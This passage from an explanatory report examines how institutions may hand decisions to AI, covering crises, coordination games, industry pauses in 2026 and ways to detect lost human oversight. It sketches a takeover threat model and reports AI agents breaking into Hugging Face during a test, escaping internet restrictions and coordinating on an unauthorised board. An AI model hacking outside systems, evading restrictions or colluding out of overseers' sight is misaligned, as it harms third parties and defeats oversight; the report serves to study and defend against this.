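A takeover could also fail at any of these steps. An early, clumsy attempt might alert people while they could still disconnect the systems, and AI systems from different developers might not cooperate. But copies of one model could share the same hidden flaw and act alike without having to cooperate. If institutions had already delegated many decisions to that model, it would have less control left to seize, so gradual delegation would make a sudden takeover easier even if each delegation had looked harmless.

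### Delegation in an emergency

In a crisis, a government may hand decisions to AI within a week, when it would otherwise have debated the change for years. When the covid-19 pandemic closed American businesses in 2020, new claims for unemployment benefits rose from roughly 200,000 a week to about 6 million. Washington State brought in the National Guard to help with its backlog. If capable AI had been available, a governor might instead have let it decide the claims, perhaps under an emergency order that needed no new law.

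War creates similar pressure. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which great powers do not fight each other directly. One dataset lists 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. The paper describes three ways such wars could increase the risk of losing control over AI. Armies may deploy AI systems before they are safe. States short of competent staff after years of fighting may use AI for intelligence, coordination and decisions. Wars may also make it harder to notice that a system has gone wrong and to withdraw it.

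Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their work and give no probabilities for it. They also give reasons why the effect might be small: armies value predictable equipment, AI might assist human staff without replacing them, and better monitoring might expose problems sooner. The argument depends on these states and armed groups being able to obtain highly capable AI.

Political scientists' idea of a critical juncture helps explain why crises can have lasting effects. Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define it as a relatively short period when people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. They stress that such a period can end with the old arrangement still in place. For example, a minister who has the chance to automate an agency during a pandemic might instead hire 2,000 temporary caseworkers.

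Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology for *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They found that a policy often stays stable for a long time because a small circle of specialists controls it while others pay little attention. When attention shifts, outsiders get involved and the policy can change quickly. American nuclear power had little organised opposition in the 1950s, but by the 1970s its critics had reached Congress, regulators and the courts, and orders for new reactors collapsed. Baumgartner and Jones later argued that change comes in larger bursts where it faces more obstacles, because pressure builds up first. On that view, the institutions that adopt AI most slowly could eventually change most suddenly. The nuclear example also suggests that a disaster caused by AI could lead to sudden restrictions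 on it.

Some emergency measures outlast the emergency. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. It ended two years later, but by then France had written versions of several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. Britain ended wartime food rationing only in 1954. Rationing inconvenienced almost everyone, and shops could easily return to normal trade. Emergency software that paid benefits within a day could be harder to remove, because it would have fewer opponents and the agency might no longer have the staff to replace it. An emergency order that expired after 90 days would force a review, but a legislature could keep renewing it.

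### The "social singularity"

Jedlička's "social singularity" is a reaction to the prospect of a technological singularity, at which AI would start to advance far beyond human control or understanding. The reaction must be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protests and delays to regulation do not count. Because it responds to something that has not happened yet, a social singularity could come before a technological one or instead of it.

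Jedlička compares this with a bank run, in which a bank fails because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money, even if its finances were sound. Expectations about AI could speed up a transition in the same way. A government that believes its rival will soon have superintelligence may relax its safety rules, and the rival may then do the same. An expectation can also prevent the outcome people expect. If voters believe AI will soon take their jobs, they may elect a government that bans it from those jobs.

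Jedlička expects a divided society, in which the perceived cause of lay-offs may matter more than the actual cause. If a company dismisses 3,000 employees because of a bad investment but the public thinks AI replaced them, opposition to AI will still grow.

Organised opposition to AI already exists, but it is small compared with the technology's spread. Jedlička's August 2026 paper lists hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and collective bargaining and strikes over the use of AI at work. He concludes that the protests are too small to halt the spread of AI but could grow if they merge with other grievances, such as anger at surveillance. Local opponents have achieved more by stopping American data centres. Cancelling a data centre can slow AI development, but ministries can still use existing software.

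Expectations also affect the decisions of people who work on AI. Chan and colleagues, for example, have called for safeguards before an intelligence explosion. The American and Chinese governments treat leadership in AI as a matter of military strength, which encourages each to move faster. So far these pressures have changed budgets and individual projects but have not produced the kind of break Jedlička describes.

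His idea is difficult to test because he doesn't specify how powerful a response must be to count. He accepts that the timing of such a response is hard to predict, and cites Kuran on how revolutions surprise even the people who take part. A revolt against AI could bring down a government that supported AI, but suppressing the revolt might strengthen the existing order and delay further change for decades.

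## Infrastructure and the capacity to coordinate

Infrastructure can slow a handover to AI or speed it up. AI systems need power, chips and data centres, which take years to build. They also need machine-readable records, which many public offices lack. But once thousands of institutions run on the same platform, its supplier can change how they all operate within hours.

### Power and chips

By August 2026, developers had asked to connect more than 1,800 large projects to the main Texas power grid. Texas Tribune (2026) reported that they requested over 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and that data centres accounted for about 90% of the new requests. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

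Developers will never build many of these projects. In September, the grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), put 204 projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier. It excluded 373 others, totalling 302.2 gigawatts, from its first joint study of large users, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The top tier alone would still add the equivalent of almost three-quarters of the grid's record demand.

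Connections were slow even before the state intervened. In June, ERCOT expected to finish the transmission plan for these projects in autumn 2027 (Texas Energy Report, *PUC Approves ERCOT's Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users*, 2026). On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres in the queue. ERCOT paused the study the same day and stopped approving new connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres in September, but the state had begun issuing them again by 16 November. As of 28 November, National Law Review knew of no notice lifting ERCOT's pause. ERCOT's findings were due on 10 December.

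The pause has large gaps. It does not cover data centres under construction that already have approval to connect, those that generate their own power, or those in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). Developers can also build in other states, although Utility Dive noted that in July New York stopped approving new data centres for up to a year.

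Advanced AI chips are scarce because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's supply, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Shortages of chips and electricity limit AI research more than office work, because training a leading model takes far more computing power than using one to assess a small agency's claims.

### Old records

Scattered records are an older obstacle in many government offices. A benefits agency might keep addresses in one database, earnings in another and medical evidence on paper. AI software cannot decide a claim until somebody connects these records and settles which is right when they conflict.

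The British government's *State of digital government review* (2025) estimated that 28% of central government systems were outdated "legacy" technology in 2024, up from 26% a year earlier. New Jersey's governor appealed in April 2020 for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because the state's unemployment system still depended on it and claims were surging. AI can now help translate such code, but an agency still has to check that the new program pays every claimant the right amount, which is difficult if the old code is the only full record of the rules.

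### One supplier, thousands of institutions

Offices that have already moved to a shared platform can change much faster. Suppose 3,000 local agencies rent the same case-management software, and the supplier adds AI recommendations that are on by default. Unlike AT&T, which had to convert its exchanges city by city, the supplier could reach every agency in one day. Each agency would have to turn the recommendations off to keep working as before.

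On 19 July 2024, a single update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, even though CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes. CrowdStrike's software protects computers against attack and receives frequent updates about new threats. This update defined 21 data fields, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing field, it crashed the whole computer.

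CrowdStrike's faulty update hit less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. Many could not stay on long enough to download the fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. CrowdStrike later began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over when they received them.

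People noticed CrowdStrike's faulty update at once because it crashed their computers. An update that made benefit software slightly more likely to refuse disabled claimants would cause no crash, and each agency might attribute the extra refusals to a local change in claims.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists correlated failures among the dangers of networks of similar AI systems. Suppose each of 1,000 agencies has a 1% chance of a serious software failure in any year. If their systems fail independently, about ten agencies fail each year, and hardly ever more than 20. If they all share one system with the same 1% risk, no agency fails in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 fail together in the other year. The average is ten failures a year in both cases, but when every agency fails at once, there are no working agencies left to help the others.

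### When machines act faster than people can respond

Automated systems can also react to one another before anyone understands what is happening. On 6 May 2010, a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows the American share market. The program set its pace by recent trading volume, regardless of price or time. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, fast trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. This raised trading volume, which made the program sell faster.

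The futures fell more than 5% in under five minutes. The fall spread to individual shares, and over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier. Some shares sold for a cent. Economists still dispute how much of this "flash crash" the original seller caused, and American prosecutors later charged a London trader with placing deceptive orders that contributed to it.

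At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic rule at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon recovered. The pause was too short for anyone to assess the market. People regained control through the rule, which they had written in advance and which broke the feedback between the programs.

The rules that followed gave people more time. Regulators introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares in June 2010. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500, an index of large companies, has stopped American share trading for 15 minutes. This "circuit breaker" halted the market four times in March 2020. Pauses can also add to confusion. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses in individual securities made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth.

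A benefits agency could similarly stop its software and have staff decide claims if the share of refused claims moved by more than three percentage points in a week. Pausing is easier for exchanges because they measure prices continuously, every trade passes through their systems, and a short halt does little lasting harm. An agency that stops its software needs people who can still decide claims, or the pause will leave claimants without money.

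### What coordination requires

An exchange can halt its own market, but separate firms or governments must first agree to stop. Coordination capacity is their ability to agree on a common course, keep to it and detect those who do not. It has five parts:

- shared information, so that the parties know roughly the same facts about the risk and about one another;
- agreement on what each of them will do;
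- verification, a way to check that they do it;
- enforcement, a cost for those who break the agreement;
- the ability to reverse, so that they can undo a step that turns out badly.

Suppose two insurers, North and South, are each deciding whether people or AI should settle claims. The table shows their yearly profits in millions of dollars, with North's listed first.

| | South keeps people | South uses AI |
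|---|---|---|
| North keeps people | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| North uses AI | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

A firm that switches to AI alone saves on wages and wins customers from its rival. If both switch, competition passes the savings on to customers, and both firms pay rising prices to the same AI supplier. This creates a prisoner's dilemma for two rival firms, North and South. If South doesn't switch, North earns $12 million by switching instead of $10 million. If South does, North earns $7 million by switching instead of $5 million. The same is true for South, so both switch and earn $7 million each, although both would rather have stayed at $10 million.

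If a rule fines a firm $5 million for switching while the other keeps its people, and an inspector catches 60% of breaches, the expected fine is $3 million. The payoff for switching alone then drops from 12 to 9, so neither firm gains by switching first any more. But if South has already switched, North should still follow, because 7 is better than 5. North should keep its people only if it thinks the chance that South will do so is above two-thirds.

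A fine that applied even when both firms switched would cut that payoff from 7 to 4, and keeping people would be the better choice in every case. That also depends on how many breaches the inspector catches. If she caught only 30%, the expected fine would be $1.5 million, less than the $2 million gained by switching, and both firms would switch again.

Two real insurers could not simply sign such a deal. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to keep costs high, and customers would lose the lower prices. A regulator would have to make the rule and show that human decisions were worth the extra cost.

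### Two countries in a race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies similar reasoning to countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thought in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country either develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates by putting less effort into reducing risk. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse or loss of control. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one-half, of finishing first.

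Acceleration is the better choice whatever the rival does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, so the left side is 20. If c is 10, a country that accelerates alone can expect 70, compared with 60 if both hold back, so both accelerate and get 50. If c is 30, accelerating alone brings only 50, less than the 60 from holding back together, so mutual restraint becomes stable.

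Mutual acceleration also remains stable, because once one country accelerates, both face the danger anyway, and the other would only reduce its chance of winning by slowing down. Fear of the technology can therefore stop a race only if each side expects the other to stop too.

Abraham and colleagues also model the race over many rounds. If normal development yields more in the meantime, even a country tempted to accelerate may hold back as long as AGI seems far away. The prize matters more as AGI gets closer, so restraint is hardest to maintain when the danger is greatest.

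The model assumes that exactly one country is certain to build AGI, which rules out an agreement not to build it. It also assumes that governments direct their companies and that both sides see the same risks. The last assumption is doubtful for the United States and China.

### Pauses, promises and talks in 2026

AI companies and governments tried several kinds of restraint in 2026. In an attack from 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its incident report. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during tests, paused its riskier training for several weeks.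 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September after an agent got round its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India.

The companies showed that they could stop a training run, and outside investigators' published reports on the July attack provided some shared information. But the companies had made no promises to each other, so there was nothing to verify or enforce, and each chose its own restart date.

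In February, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. North and South reason the same way in the payoff table. But Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some work that summer without a deal, presumably because they feared what their own models might do next. Such fears make restraint easier than it is in the table, at least for a few weeks after an accident.

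In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likened political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. His *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

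Evaluators inside a company might be able to verify whether a training run had stopped, depending on their access, but the companies had not agreed on a common pace for them to check. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" could add public agreement among its signatories, but a letter provides no inspectors or fines to enforce it.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls, but that is not the same as showing rivals that the company has slowed down. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super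 Intelligence Force".

A few days before the accord, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). He also expected them to share good practice in testing models before release, and said the talks would continue at a meeting planned for the following week in Shenzhen.

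An incident channel supplies shared information, and common testing methods could later help with verification. But neither Bessent's speech nor the September announcement limited either country's AI development, so inspectors would have no limits to verify. Trump had also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The channel may still be worth having. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can build a world in which they keep meaningful agency only if rival powers remain stable enough to allow it.

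### How officials choose when time seems short

RAND has tested how officials might respond to an AI crisis in a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". Its staff ran 52 of them across nine scenarios in about a year, according to Rich Girven of RAND. In a typical two-hour session, ten to sixteen people play the president's senior security advisers, and the crisis changes halfway through.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions. In the scenario, participants first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. Then an American company claimed to have reached it already and asked for government support. Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who thought the first country to build it would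 gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants more worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China.

Even a mistaken belief about speed can therefore remove the checks that would have slowed a decision. For this reason, participants wanted the government to be able to independently assess a company's claim to have reached AGI.

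*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another scenario, which began with a cyberattack of unknown origin that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants wanted to prepare for conflict around Taiwan in case China was responsible, but they needed China's help to isolate networks quickly if the cause was a rogue AI system, and they could not easily do both. They also had no ready plan for shutting down infected machines. A few measures, such as strengthening the defences of power and water systems, made sense in either case.

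RAND ran a scenario about an AI-designed virus ten times with 119 people. Participants gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*). Noticing a threat earlier leaves more time to agree on a response.

These exercises are weak evidence about what a real government would do. RAND wrote the crises and chose the participants, and only 17 of the 50 people in the cyberattack sessions were current or former officials. No participant faced voters or the consequences of a mistake. The sessions are more useful for finding missing tools, such as a way to trace an attack, than for predicting decisions.

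### Whether AI could improve coordination

AI might help people coordinate. Hammond and colleagues mention help with cooperation as a benefit of advanced AI, but their report does not examine it. AI systems could monitor the power use of data centres, compare two countries' incident reports overnight, or find treaty wording that both sides could accept. In the insurers' example, the rule would work if software raised the inspector's success rate from 30% to 60%.

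AI seems most useful for sharing information and verifying promises, where the difficulty is often the amount of material to review. It can help less with enforcement if a government is unwilling to punish its own leading company. Firms could also use AI to hide breaches, which might bring the inspector's success rate back down to 30%.

AI systems may also become better at coordinating with one another than people are at supervising them. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated during an OpenAI test exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

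Two rivals would also have to trust the AI that checked compliance with their agreement. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a system the other has built, so they would need one that both could examine, or two whose results they could compare. They would also need people who understood the agreement well enough to change it, or they might coordinate successfully but lose effective control over the terms.

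## Signs that an institution is weakening or losing human control

An institution can weaken in three ways that are easy to confuse. It loses competence when it does its job worse, for example when a benefits agency pays late or pays the wrong people. It loses accountability when the people it affects can no longer get reasons for its decisions, have mistakes corrected or remove those responsible. It loses human control when people can no longer control what it decides.

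People can lose control of an institution that still works well. A tax authority might use AI for all its assessments, make fewer errors than before and answer every complaint within a day, even though no official could change how the software treats a self-employed builder. A court with a six-year backlog is weak, but it is still under human control if its judges decide every case.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme failed in the first two ways while people stayed in charge. From 2015 to 2019, welfare officials used software to average people's yearly income across fortnights, and demanded money back when the result did not match what recipients had reported. Recipients often had to prove that they owed nothing. A federal judge later found that at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts had been raised against about 433,000 people. But ministers had chosen to run the scheme this way, and the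 government was able to drop the method in November 2019. Bad service is therefore not enough to show that people have lost control, and a smooth handover to AI could happen without it.

### RAND's model of lost agency

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, define control by which groups can settle a decision. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of combining individual preferences into a group decision. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle the outcome, and it is minimal if it needs every member to do so.

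Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people can lose control. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power. In AI agenda control, AI systems influence which options reach the people who decide. To track the shift, they propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

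Suppose a committee of five people and four AI systems decides by majority vote, so any five members can settle a question. The committee then replaces one person with an AI system.

| | Five people, four AI systems | Four people, five AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 5 | 5 |
| Minimal decisive coalitions | 126 | 126 |
| Those made up only of people | 1 | 0 |
| Those in which people are the majority | 81 | 45 |
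| Those made up only of AI systems | 0 | 1 |

Before the change, the five people could decide anything by agreeing among themselves, whereas afterwards the five AI systems can do so. The number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same, so the change is visible only in their membership.

Replacing a person with an AI system combines the first two pathways. Either pathway alone would take two steps to give AI systems a majority. If two people left and nobody replaced them, four AI systems would outvote three people. If the committee kept its five people and added two AI systems, the AI systems would have six of the eleven votes.

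People can lose most of their influence before either of these happens. Suppose the original four AI systems always vote alike, perhaps because they run on the same model, while each of the five people is independently equally likely to vote either way. The people still hold a majority, but the AI systems win about 97% of votes, because they lose only when all five people oppose them, which happens in one vote out of 32 on average.

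In the model's terminal state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Power is then concentrated, but the coalition could be three AI systems or three ministers, so an analyst also has to look at who is in it. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from an end state in which AI systems were in control: the systems would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly and complex.

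Few institutions are as simple as a committee with nine votes. A ministry's decision might need a lawyer's approval, a budget officer's signature and a minister's interest, and no document lists everyone who could have stopped it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as critical infrastructure and military decisions. These minimums would help protect against disenfranchisement, but an official who approves everything would satisfy them.

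### Agenda control without a changed vote

AI systems can influence outcomes by controlling the agenda, even when they have no votes. Suppose a benefits agency's nine-member board must spend a surplus on higher payments, faster decisions or better appeals. Three members rank the options in that order. Three others prefer faster decisions, then appeals, then payments. The last three prefer appeals, then payments, then faster decisions.

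Each option now beats one rival by six votes to three and loses to the other by the same margin. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If the board votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes determines which option wins.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments or faster decisions | Payments | Payments or appeals | Appeals |
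| Faster decisions or appeals | Faster decisions | Faster decisions or payments | Payments |
| Appeals or payments | Appeals | Appeals or faster decisions | Faster decisions |

Software that drafts the board's agenda could therefore produce any of the three outcomes, even though every member would vote as they would have anyway and every decisive coalition would still consist only of people.

Real boards may rarely have such a cycle, but the software can influence a vote without a cycle by leaving out an option. If it never lists higher payments, the board chooses faster decisions over appeals by six votes to three. Boudreaux calls this kind of influence practically invisible because people never learn about the options the AI left out.

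An agency could check for it by having staff list their own options for a sample of decisions before they see the software's list. Boudreaux works in a similar way, setting out his ideas before he asks an AI model anything. If the staff's lists regularly contained good options that the software's lacked, the board would have reason to worry. The comparison might also show that the software widens the staff's choice by finding options they miss.

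### What a falling override rate means

Boudreaux suggests tracking changes in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. Overrides are the easiest of these to count, but they may also be the easiest to misread.

Suppose officials at a benefits agency overrode 8% of the software's recommendations two years ago and override 1% now. Managers may conclude that the software has improved, while a union says that officials no longer read the files. If officials never overturn a correct recommendation, the override rate is the share of recommendations that are wrong multiplied by the share of those errors that officials catch, so a fall in either share could explain the drop.

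| | Two years ago | Now, if the software improved | Now, if attention lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are wrong | 10% | 1.25% | 10% |
| Share of these that officials catch | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Override rate | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions per 10,000 claims | 200 | 25 | 900 |
| Officials' catches among 200 planted errors | 160 | 160 | 20 |

Officials may rarely override software because it is rarely wrong or because they miss its errors. A supervisor can find out which by adding 200 files with known errors to the officials' work and counting how many they catch. Even 20 files would usually be enough, because attentive officials would catch about 16 and inattentive ones about 2. The supervisor can also use the result to estimate the software's error rate. If officials override 1% of recommendations and catch 10% of planted errors, about 10% of recommendations are probably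 wrong.

Airports already use software called threat image projection, which adds pictures of weapons to X-ray scans of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices.

Both explanations can be true, because people are worse at finding rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Software that makes fewer errors could therefore make its reviewers less attentive.

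Planted errors have to be about as hard to find as real ones. A file with an impossible date of birth tests very little. The test also can't cover types of mistake that nobody has thought of. The supervisor must remove the planted files before they affect a claimant. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a similar procedure for testing AI systems' judgement in science, which includes comparing results with and without an explicit instruction to look for errors. If human officials did much better with the instruction, that would suggest they can find mistakes but normally don't look for them.

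Officials' confidence is a poor substitute for such a test. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote code. Because they ran generic checks, they missed defects that caused no visible failure, yet they felt confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies in which people missed small but consequential errors in an agent's record of its work. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

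*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high override rate doesn't prove good supervision either, because officials might be overturning correct recommendations. It recommends reading individual cases as well as counting corrections. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests auditing a sample of the cases where officials agree with a recommendation. It also suggests requiring officials to give reasons whether they agree or disagree, which would remove the incentive to approve a recommendation to avoid paperwork.

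People sometimes defer less to a tool as time passes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on judges in Kentucky who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

### Time, scope and late discoveries

Time per decision is most informative when it is too short for anyone to have read the file. A modest drop is harder to interpret, because people can sometimes decide faster without becoming less accurate, as they did with Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display.

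The scope of delegation includes how much an AI system can do before a person intervenes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. If an agency raised that limit from ten steps to 1,000, its staff might give the same number of approvals a day, but each approval would cover far more of the system's work. An agency should also record how much money is involved and whether the result could be reversed.

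Another sign is a growing share of defects found only after human review, which would probably mean that the reviews are getting weaker. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether a person reviewed each piece of AI-generated work, and whether any defects were found during the review, after it, or once the work was in use.

A benefits agency could use successful appeals in the same way, but only if claimants can appeal. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns that people may stay silent because they don't know the procedure or fear the consequences. It recommends checking whether the appeals process is accessible, how long it takes, how often it leads to a correction and whether a different person re-examines the case. A fall in appeals might mean better decisions or lost accountability, and a supervisor could investigate which by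 re-examining a random sample of unchallenged refusals.

### Whether doctors lose their skill

People who rely on AI may lose the skill they would need to correct or replace it. Medicine has the best evidence so far, because doctors sometimes work without the AI they normally use.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. It was used only on some days, so the researchers could see how well the same 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, did without it.

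In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below their earlier rate without it.

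The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The patients differed slightly between the two periods, and the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The largest falls came at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, which could partly reflect chance. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

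A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies, from before the doctors used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

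| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last periods. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The comparable figure for adenomas in Poland was 0.69, below that interval, so a fall that large seems unlikely in Norway. The evidence is weaker for the less experienced doctors, three of whom performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

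Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian veterans also gained nothing measurable from AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

Other evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, discusses a three-year study in which Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues caution that the doctors may simply have improved with practice over such a long period.

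All these doctors kept performing colonoscopies, but caseworkers whose agency had given their job to software would get no practice, and new recruits would never have learned the work. An agency could measure the loss of skill by having staff decide a random sample of claims without the software every few months. Moon and Boudreaux recommend such tests of reversibility, which assess whether an organisation could restore human decision-making if it had to.

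### Personal decisions handed to a chatbot

Outside work, people also ask AI what to think and do. *Who's in Charge?* looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to hand over personal decisions. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of conversations.

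Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

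Rates of potential disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. The researchers could not tell why, but the mix of users giving ratings may have changed, or people may have become more willing to confide in an AI. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general. An institution should therefore be cautious about treating staff satisfaction as evidence that staff still make the decisions.

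The study covers only one company's product and usually measures potential rather than actual harm, because a single conversation seldom shows what the user did next. In a validation test, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but many could still have differed by one level. The data also come from consumers, so they don't show how often a judge or caseworker asks AI what to decide.

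Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, since AI companies hold the data. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies often use their published analyses to answer their own questions. In spring 2026 it let three outside institutions design and run their own studies on Claude usage data.

### What national indices miss

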